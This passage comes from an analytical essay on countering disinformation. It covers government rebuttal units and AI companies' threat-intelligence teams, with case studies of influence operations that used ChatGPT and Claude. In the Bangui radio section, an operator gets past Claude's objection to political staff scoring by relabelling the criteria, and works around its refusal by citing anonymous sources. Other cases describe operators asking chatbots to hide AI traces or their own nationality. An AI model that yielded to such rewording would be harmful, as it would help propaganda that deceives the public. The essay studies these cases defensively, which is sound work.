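Dennis Kux wanted diplomats rather than the CIA to lead the working group so that its rebuttals would be more credible. In the foreword to Schoen and Lamb's history, a former director of national intelligence and a colleague draw a related lesson from the Pentagon's representatives, who strengthened the group without leading it. Military and intelligence officers can therefore supply evidence and expertise to a unit without running it.

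A small office attached to the prime minister or cabinet, as in France, avoids some of the rivalry between ministries, but it also puts the unit very close to the politician who would gain most from a convenient accusation. The outside committee is meant to reduce this risk. In a country where politicians have already fought over such units, the committee would need members chosen by the opposition. A separate agency like Sweden's is more distant from political leaders, though it may find it harder to get secret information from the intelligence services.

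In the United States, local officials are usually better placed than a federal unit to tell the public that an election story is fake, as they were in Bucks County. A federal unit could send its evidence to election officials in every state at the same time, so that no president could choose which officials to warn.

### Part-time experts or a standing staff?

According to *What's Old Is New Again*, the State Department had its own office for the subject, with four or five full-time professionals, in addition to the working group's part-time members. In 2022 the Global Engagement Center had more than thirty times as many people as that office. The Center had a far wider task, so its size isn't evidence of waste, but the comparison does show that a larger staff can't make up for missing authority.

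Part-time membership worked when officials detected about one forgery a month, but it would fail against hundreds of fakes a week. A modern unit needs permanent staff to sort and group fakes and keep records. Experts on loan from other agencies could still meet weekly to judge attributions, as the working group did.

The permanent staff should mostly be public employees. The inspector general criticised the Global Engagement Center for relying too heavily on contractors, who may take their knowledge with them when a contract ends. The working group had a milder version of this problem when its few experts left.

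### A duty to publish

A legal duty to report proved more durable than any office. Congress required the working group's reports, so they continued even after the State Department lost interest.

The recent American laws mainly protected offices instead. The Global Engagement Center's law had an expiry date, so its opponents could end it by letting the law expire. The Foreign Malign Influence Center was better protected because the government could not formally close it until the end of 2028, but Gabbard emptied it anyway by spreading its duties among other offices. The Brennan Center's *Trump Administration Cuts Make Elections More Vulnerable to Foreign Influence and Disinformation* (2026) says that this fragmented the work.

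A law could require specific work from the government, such as telling election officials about a credible foreign operation within 24 hours and publishing an annual account of every operation it had investigated. An administration could still break such a law, but a missing report is easier to notice than an office left without staff.

A duty to publish may lead the unit to fill its reports with campaigns that nobody had noticed, and so publicize them. The unit should therefore be allowed to stay silent about a campaign at the time and explain why later. Its annual account should also record its mistakes and the operations that reached almost no one.

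### Who may stop a publication?

The working group kept quiet about the transcript that Kux had traced to Israel's consul general because of diplomatic worries, and apparently lost George Shultz's support for the same reason. The EU has also been accused of letting diplomatic worries affect what it published. In April 2020 the *New York Times* reported that the EU's diplomatic service had softened a report on Chinese disinformation about Covid-19 after complaints from Beijing. Josep Borrell, the EU's foreign policy chief, denied giving in to pressure.

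Some objections to publication are legitimate. An informant may die if a detail becomes public, and a government may have good reason not to accuse another just before a summit. Danger to an informant can justify leaving out evidence for decades, but diplomatic timing should justify only a delay, perhaps of 30 days. A minister would have to request the delay in writing, and the annual account would later disclose it.

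Diplomats should have no power to delay a denial, because a denial accuses nobody and soon loses its value. Under this rule, the working group could have told Ed Koch that his transcript was forged and argued about Israel afterwards.

### No domestic targets and no forgeries of its own

The unit will constantly come across citizens repeating what foreign operators write. Members of Congress repeated the false story about President Zelensky's yachts, for example. The unit should be able to say that the story came from a Russian operation and show how it spread, but it should not keep files on Americans who believed it or ask a platform to remove their posts. If a citizen knowingly worked for a foreign service, that is a matter for the police and the courts, which have rules of evidence.

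All contact with platforms should leave a public record. The unit could send companies technical details, such as the accounts and web addresses behind a campaign, and publish the same list once doing so would no longer help the operators. The public could then see whether a request concerned a fake BBC page or a post insulting a minister, though this would not satisfy people who think governments should never talk to platforms. Grants also need a rule. The proposal that Congress rejected in 2024 was a sensible start, as it would have denied money to groups that use it for partisan work or to suppress domestic speech. A stricter version would refuse grants to any organisation that rates domestic news outlets, because the Global Engagement Center's troubles came partly from work it said it wasn't funding.

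Cold War experience gives equally good support for banning the unit itself from using deception. Britain's Information Research Department forged documents, which made later British denials harder to believe. Kux's group avoided this problem by leaving covert work to a separate committee, although several people attended both.

American policy moved the other way in 2026. About a year after closing the State Department's last dedicated office, Rubio told embassies to counter hostile propaganda themselves. In a cable, he directed them to use X and work with the military's psychological operations units, according to a Reuters report by Satter. He also told them to recruit local influencers and academics to carry American messages, which the *Guardian* described as a way to make American-funded material "feel locally organic".

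The policy is partly reasonable. FDD (2026), a Washington research institute, points out that embassies can watch local media and already know local people, and that military specialists have supported embassies for decades, for instance against drug trafficking in Colombia. The working group also relied on embassies, but it gave them a central team to analyse what they found. Uren (2026), in *American Diplomats to Fight Propaganda … on X*, doubts that busy embassies can deal with well-funded campaigns if each works alone, and warns that the Pentagon and the State Department want different things.

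Uren's example is a CIA deception from the same month. The agency planted a false report that a missing American airman was already leaving Iran by road, while the military was still trying to rescue him. Uren considers it a tightly limited operation that was unlikely to hurt civilians, and few people would object to it. But Iranian journalists would then have reason to doubt the same officials, or their close partners, when they say a document is forged. A unit that never deceives anyone can't guarantee that the rest of its government is honest, but it can at least point to its own honest record.

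### Would teaching the public work better?

Calder Walton, the historian who wrote *What's Old Is New Again*, thinks governments should focus mainly on the public. He believes the most effective defence is a generation-long, "whole-of-society" effort to give people accurate information and teach them digital literacy, the skill of judging what they see online. Intelligence agencies would contribute by working with other parts of government and with private companies. Walton would keep rebutting false claims, since he believes the methods of the 1980s still apply, but he sees rebuttal as part of this larger effort.

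The argument for education is attractive when fakes are easy to make. A reader who habitually checks the source of a startling claim is protected against many campaigns at once, whereas a unit has to answer each new one. Education also avoids most of the censorship dispute, because it leaves citizens to decide what is true. Sweden has already made one agency responsible for both educating the public and responding to campaigns.

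The evidence for such training is weaker than the reasoning behind it, since researchers know little about how long its benefits last. A course that just tells students to distrust what they see could also help politicians who call real recordings fake. Teaching people where to check a claim is probably more useful than teaching them to look for odd hands or unnatural voices, because newer AI models keep reducing these flaws.

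The other difficulty is that such courses take years to reach the electorate. A pupil who started one in 2026 might not vote until the 2030s, and most current voters left school long ago. A well-educated public also wouldn't have helped the foreign minister when a KGB officer showed him a forged letter in private. Education can reduce the number of people who believe a fake, but somebody still has to tell the county, the minister or the newspaper that it exists.

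## How should an AI company's response team be built?

An AI company's response team should be free to publish its findings without approval from the company's sales or lobbying staff. It should also let outsiders inspect its private evidence, because the public has to take much of that evidence on trust. The team can watch people preparing an influence operation, which governments in the 1980s could rarely do, but it sees only the work that passes through the company's own product.

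### What the company can see

Soviet forgers finished most of their work before any outsider could see a document. Disinformation operators now do much of that early work with chatbots. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes nine influence operations that used its AI model, Claude. Social media companies usually notice an operation after its posts start circulating, but Anthropic may see people planning the campaign, choosing targets and writing the material.

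These conversations can reveal what an operator knew and intended. Someone in rural Bangladesh who used Claude to invent stories supporting the Awami League party wrote that "no one knows the news is fake". Iranian propagandists hid their location with VPNs and foreign phone numbers, then named their institutions and jobs in their conversations with Claude. Another operator's standing instructions listed the senior United Arab Emirates officials who were to receive the work. The working group could learn such things only from a defector or an informant.

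Account and payment records can connect activity that looks separate. The Bangladeshi operator rotated through 29 Claude accounts. Meta, which sells advertising, could see that one Russian network had paid in US dollars, euros and Guatemalan quetzales. But payment records can mislead. In one of Anthropic's hacking cases, criminals used a stolen access key for an AI service for about three weeks, so the bills would presumably have led investigators to the victim.

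### What it can't see

The developer of an open-weight model publishes the numerical values that make it work, so anyone with suitable computers can run it without any company seeing their prompts. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) notes that China's strategy of "cyber special operations" emphasises locally run, open-weight Chinese models.

Operators also divide their work between services. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) warns that operators may use different AI models at different stages. The Bangladeshi operator had Claude write at least 1,500 image prompts, probably for another company's model, since Claude did not generate images. Once the material leaves Claude, Anthropic has to rely on public posts, other companies' data and outside researchers.

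These gaps also affect which operations a company finds. It can catch only people who use its product, and it probably catches careless users more often. Anthropic says its published cases aren't typical of misuse. The reports therefore can't show how many operations exist, just as the number of forgeries American officials detected couldn't show how many the KGB made.

Seeing an operation early doesn't guarantee an early ban, either. Anthropic says it stopped a network run by LKM Company, a French advertising agency, before the network could build a real audience. By then the agency's roughly 70 fake news sites had published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages. In another case, a former editor-in-chief of the Russian state outlet Sputnik Moldova used Claude to write articles, and amplified false claims about Moldova's president before the election of 28 September 2025. The report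 covers activity that Anthropic disrupted from December 2025 onwards, so the company acted at least two months after the vote.

### What the companies published in 2026

| Company | Reports in 2026 | Main records its team can search |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | February, June, August and October | ChatGPT accounts and conversations |
| Anthropic | September | Claude accounts and conversations |
| Google | February, May and a later report | Use of Gemini, and evidence from break-ins that its Mandiant staff investigate |
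| Meta | March and August | Accounts, pages and advertising on Facebook and Instagram |

Meta's *H2 2026 Adversarial Threat Report* (2026) states that every covert network it described had used generative AI in some form. Meta still found the networks through their behaviour and technical traces, which AI does little to hide. Meta admits that disruption "rarely eliminates" a threat. Doppelganger, the Russian campaign of copied news sites, stopped on Meta's platforms in late January 2026 but returned in March, now targeting Hungary shortly before an election there.

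Google writes mostly about hacking. In February, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) reported that attackers were using AI to speed up researching targets, deceiving people and writing malicious software. By May, the group was describing a move towards AI use on an industrial scale. The later report, listed on Google Cloud's *Threat Intelligence* page, also covers the misuse of other companies' tools. Microsoft published often before the 2024 American election, and the influence reports featured on its threat analysis page date from that year.

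### The International Burke Institute

OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes an investigation of AI-generated social media posts that led to a group of ChatGPT accounts, which very likely originated in Russia. The users wrote their prompts in Russian, asked mostly for comments in English and told ChatGPT to hide any sign that they were Russian.

Most of the comments promoted the International Burke Institute, a supposed community of experts with an address in Israel. Its "sovereignty index" was favourable to Russia and critical of Western countries. One user also produced German posts for a Telegram channel called "Lahme Ente" ("lame duck"). Another made logos for a dozen channels and repeatedly asked for summaries of their activity in Russian.

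OpenAI examined 36 articles on the institute's website, which ChatGPT had not written, and found that the operators had copied 34 from elsewhere, sometimes crediting the wrong person. A page about Germany called the government the "Svetofor coalition". Germans called it the "traffic-light coalition", and *svetofor* is Russian for "traffic light". This was the same kind of mistake as "competent bodies", and operators who use poor translation software still make it.

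Typical posts got few views, though the Telegram channels generally had 10,000 to 20,000 followers each. OpenAI banned the accounts and passed information to Meta, which removed 24 accounts and pages with about 400 followers in total. The operators had spent about $6,400 on advertising on Meta, or $16 per follower, though many people may have seen the advertisements without following anything.

Neither company named a sponsor. OpenAI also found signs that a few real people in Israel had represented the institute at conferences, but couldn't determine how they were connected to the Russian users.

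### A radio station in Bangui

Anthropic learned of an operation in the Central African Republic from INPACT and All Eyes on Wagner, researchers who had investigated the Russian mercenary company Wagner. A Russian speaker in Bangui, the capital, was using Claude to prepare daily material for Radio Lengo Songo, a station Wagner had created and funded. The operator asked Claude to make pro-Russian and anti-French points and to remove anything that made the text sound like AI.

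Claude also helped to manage the staff. It drafted contracts that required loyalty to the country's president and to "Russia and its contingent", scored employees' articles and recommended whom to dismiss. When Claude pointed out that the scoring was political, the operator relabelled the criteria in neutral terms and continued. Claude refused to name real people as militants, which the operator wanted it to do to provoke action by the security forces. The operator attributed the claims to anonymous sources instead. The operator also forged gendarmerie and defence ministry documents using original design files.

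Anthropic placed the operation in Category Four of the six-part Breakout Scale because the station broadcast the material daily and local news outlets carried it. Anthropic gave no estimate of the audience. It removed the operator's account and organisation, which took away a writing tool but left the station with its staff and frequency. It also built automatic detection for similar behaviour.

### When the company is the target

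In June 2026 OpenAI reported on two groups of accounts that it traced to China. The operators of one, which OpenAI called "Data Center Bandwagon", posed as Americans and blamed AI data centres for higher electricity bills. They probably worked for a private Chinese technology company with provincial governments as clients. OpenAI doesn't explain in the report how it first found them. They used ChatGPT for comments, comic strips, code to automate logins, and work reports about avoiding detection on Facebook. Most of the posts that OpenAI found got little or no visible engagement.

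OpenAI needs data centres, so the campaign opposed its commercial interests. The report describes AI infrastructure as a foundation of American technological leadership. It also discusses X accounts that claimed their ChatGPT data had been compromised, a claim OpenAI calls "entirely false". Those accounts had apparently not used OpenAI's models. OpenAI linked them to the other Chinese group, "Tech and Tariffs", because of reposts and because accounts from both had quoted the same post within a few hours. That evidence is reasonable but weaker than a record of prompts, and OpenAI was judging complaints about its own security.

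Bloomberg's *OpenAI Says China-Linked Accounts Fuel US Data Center Pushback* (2026) noted that OpenAI's findings echoed recent rhetoric from others in the technology industry. In *OpenAI says China launched influence campaign to shape US attitudes*, Nickel, Khorram and Wendler (2026) expected the findings to fuel claims by Republicans and AI supporters of foreign meddling. FDD (2026) reported that Senator Tom Cotton had asked the Justice Department to investigate China-linked efforts to turn Americans against data centres.

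Americans had their own reasons to object to data centers. WIRED's *China Didn't Make People Hate Data Centers* cites a poll in which more than half supported a moratorium on new ones. Experts told the magazine that foreign interference was probably just adding to existing tensions. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI says China-linked accounts used ChatGPT to fuel opposition* (2026), independent researchers still thought the evidence of coordinated Chinese interference was thin.

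The White House had used the working group's papers in a similar way against the nuclear freeze movement in 1982. OpenAI was more careful, saying that concerns about data centres were legitimate and that the campaign did not appear to have shifted public opinion. But a campaign that almost nobody had noticed became material for a national argument because its target publicised it. When a company is the target, outside researchers should review the evidence and write the assessment of its impact. If the operation reached almost nobody, a short entry in the next regular report is enough.

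### How the companies judge reach

OpenAI and Anthropic both rate their own cases on the Breakout Scale. Anthropic rated eight of its nine cases, placing one in Category One, three in Category Two, three in Category Three and one in Category Four.

The ratings are not entirely consistent. A company in Istanbul sold a system for manipulating Malaysian elections, with about 1,000 fake accounts on X and a fake news site. Anthropic put this operation in Category Two because it had used several platforms without spreading to real communities. Anthropic put the Bangladeshi operation in Category Three, even though it also used several platforms and Anthropic found no evidence that it had reached a wider audience.

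In October 2026, OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* described a Russian operation in Latin America called "Dark Clark" and an Iranian one called "Bogus Bylines". Dark Clark's rating was the highest OpenAI had given. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026) reports that it was the first operation OpenAI had placed in Category Five. The Iranians had placed almost 100 articles under false names. OpenAI shared information about both cases with the authorities.

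The Russians used ChatGPT mainly to write reports to an unknown superior. This exposed campaigns that nobody had previously attributed to Russia, according to Huo (2026) in *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns*. They also used ChatGPT to forge supposedly leaked documents, according to Antoniuk (2026) in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*. They ran a research centre whose Latin American employees apparently did not know who they were working for.

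An operator's report to a superior is good evidence of what the operator was trying to do, but poor evidence that the operation worked. These operators had the same reasons to exaggerate as the Social Design Agency's staff. A rating should therefore count only the news stories and politicians' statements that outsiders can find for themselves.

### Compared with the working group

Outsiders can check part of the companies' evidence, for example by comparing the Burke Institute's articles with the originals. But they can't check that a particular ChatGPT account wrote a particular post, because only OpenAI has the conversation. A second company's records help. Meta had its own data on the Burke network and also found links to Russia, though it started from OpenAI's information.

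The companies often state how confident they are, whereas the working group presented its attribution of the Olympic letters as certain. But a statement of confidence is not evidence, and Anthropic's "high confidence" that UAE officials were behind one operation seems to rest mainly on files that only Anthropic holds. Dennis Kux would probably have wanted evidence he could show to an editor.

The companies have been bolder about friendly countries than the working group was over the Israeli transcript. The UAE is a close American partner. Meta exposed a commercial network based in Israel, which had 1,044 Instagram accounts, and another linked to a Ukrainian living in Bulgaria that promoted support for Ukraine's army. It would be dangerous for a government unit to act against deception by its own country's citizens, but companies can do so because they are enforcing rules their users accepted.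 Meta's *H1 2026 Adversarial Threat Report*, for example, includes a study of domestic activity in Pakistan.

The awkward cases for a company are those that could cost it money or embarrass it. Just as the State Department didn't want to upset an ally or spoil a summit, a company may not want to accuse a large customer, an investor or a government that regulates it, or to admit how much its model helped. Anthropic published some unflattering details, such as the relabelled scoring system in Bangui. It also said that its strongest models, Fable and Mythos, were involved in only one of the misuse cases, which concerned the copying of a model's abilities. That claim reassures customers, but outsiders can't check it.

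A legal duty kept the working group's reports going, but the companies publish voluntarily and can stop. Meta has moved from quarterly to twice-yearly reports, according to its own list of them. Anthropic's previous threat report came out in November 2025, ten months before the latest one.

A company could give its team most of the protection that Congress gave the working group by making three public commitments:

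- **Schedule:** the team publishes twice a year. It describes its main cases and gives the number of operations it stopped but left out, with the reasons.
- **Independence:** sales and lobbying staff may correct factual errors, but can't choose cases or delay them. The team reports to the board and not to the executives responsible for revenue.
- **Outside review:** a few researchers and a retired judge can read the private evidence under a confidentiality agreement and publish their disagreements. They must review any case that involves a major customer or an attack on the company.

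A determined chief executive could break these promises, but a reviewer could then resign in public.

### Reasons to keep some things private

Most people who discuss politics with a chatbot are not running influence operations. A journalist may ask it to shorten an article, and a campaign volunteer may ask for ten versions of a slogan. The warning signs in the Burke case also fit a Russian dissident, who might use a VPN, write about politics and ask ChatGPT to remove clues to their nationality. A team that published such a person's prompts by mistake could get them imprisoned.

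Propagandists' files can also contain private information about their victims. One operation that Anthropic linked to an exiled Iranian opposition group, the People's Mojahedin, profiled people inside Iran by city, political views and arrest history. Its operators had Claude imitate a real activist in conversations with his contacts. Even a well-meant account of the case could help the Iranian police if it included too much detail.

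The other risk, which the working group's guidance also warned about, is teaching operators how to avoid detection. The users behind Data Center Bandwagon had studied Facebook's enforcement closely and planned backup accounts, so they would presumably read a threat report just as closely.

Privacy and security justify withholding names, raw conversations and the exact signals that reveal an operator, but not the fact that an operation existed or which government was behind it. Anthropic partly addressed this problem in the LKM case by publishing a sample of the fake sites and offering the full list separately.

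### Sharing with other companies and governments

Several of these cases depended on tips from outside the company. OpenAI's information led Meta to the Burke network and Anthropic to an operator who wrote fake grassroots posts in Kenya. Researchers led Anthropic to the radio station in Bangui. Meta also publishes web addresses and other technical traces in an open repository, where small research groups can use them without belonging to an industry group.

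The law limits what the companies can pass on privately. In the United States, the Stored Communications Act of 1986 generally stops companies that carry or store people's communications from voluntarily giving the contents to anyone. It also restricts giving account records to the government, though not to other companies. The act has exceptions, including emergencies that threaten someone's life. How far it covers chatbots is unsettled. European data protection law requires a legal ground for sharing information about an identifiable person and gives extra protection to political opinions, which a propagandist's prompts are likely to reveal.

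A team can share public information much faster than private records. It can send the addresses of fake sites, the names of public accounts and a digital fingerprint of a fake file within minutes. Sharing conversations and payment details requires a lawyer and often a court order. Companies also have fewer officials to call since the cuts to the American response units.

Sharing can spread mistakes too. If every company banned an account because one company had named it, an innocent writer could lose access to most major internet services in an afternoon. Each recipient should investigate for itself, as Meta and Anthropic did, and give banned users a way to appeal.

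The team also has to ask its own company's chatbot about new fakes and check whether it repeats them, a job the working group never had. Google's and Microsoft's products repeated the false accusation against James Talarico. Meta filters material from known influence operations out of its training data, but this can't help with a story that is an hour old.

### A drill: two days before a vote

At 8 a.m. on a Sunday, an anonymous account on X posts a recording in which a county election director seems to tell a colleague to "lose" the ballots from three neighbourhoods. Polls open at 8 a.m. on Tuesday. Clint Watts, the head of Microsoft's threat analysis centre, urged particular attention to a 48-hour window like this one, according to MPR News' *Efforts by Russia, Iran and China to sway U.S. voters may escalate* (2024).

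The details here are invented, and the AI company in the drill sells both a chatbot and a voice generator.

| Hours after the post | Who acts, and how | What they withhold | Inherited or new |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–1 | The election office saves the recording and questions the director and her colleague separately. Its press officer tells reporters that it is checking. | Any guess about the maker | Inherited: embassies secured the original and asked journalists for time |
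| 0–1 | X preserves the account's records and sends the file to AI companies. | The account holder's details | New |
| 1–3 | The AI company searches for the recording among the files its voice generator has produced. Other companies do the same. | The customer's name and prompts | New |
| 1–3 | An independent audio specialist compares the voice with genuine recordings and looks for edits. | Nothing, except doubtful results until someone has checked them | Inherited method, new tools |
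| 3 | The director and local officials from both parties deny that the recording is real and show their evidence. | Suspicions about a sponsor | Inherited, but much faster |
| 3–4 | The AI company tests its chatbot's answers about the recording and makes sure it can find the denial. | Nothing; the company records any change it makes | New |
| 4–12 | X and the AI company trace the accounts that spread the recording first and look for links to known campaigns. | The signals that revealed the links | Inherited aim, new records |
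| 4–12 | The national response unit warns election offices elsewhere about similar recordings. | Secret sources | Inherited: the State Department alerted its posts by telegram |
| 12–36 | The national unit names a foreign sponsor if it has strong evidence that outsiders can check. Otherwise it says that it doesn't know. | Details that would endanger an informant | Inherited: Kux's "grand jury" rule |
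| 36–48 | The election office repeats the denial alongside instructions for voting. | Nothing | Inherited |
| After the vote | Everyone involved publishes a timeline, including mistakes. | Private data, and evidence that police still need | Inherited, except for the companies' part |

The search in hours one to three could settle the question. If the AI company finds the recording in its files, it can announce, without naming the customer, that its product generated the recording on Saturday night. That record would be much stronger evidence than a detector's score. If the company finds nothing, it should say only that, because the forger could have used a rival service or an open-weight model.

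Suppose the customer works for a candidate in the same election. Naming the customer on Monday could swing the vote on an untested accusation, and someone might have stolen the customer's account. The company should keep the records for the police, who can get a court order, and say publicly only that the recording is fake. The working group had an easier choice because its suspects were foreign officials, not candidates.

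The organisers should also run the drill at least once with a genuine recording, without telling the participants that it is genuine. In this version, the AI companies find no match, the audio specialist finds no edits, and the colleague admits that the conversation took place. Officials who have practised only denials may still issue one at hour three. The press officer should instead confirm that the recording is genuine and explain who has taken charge of the ballots.
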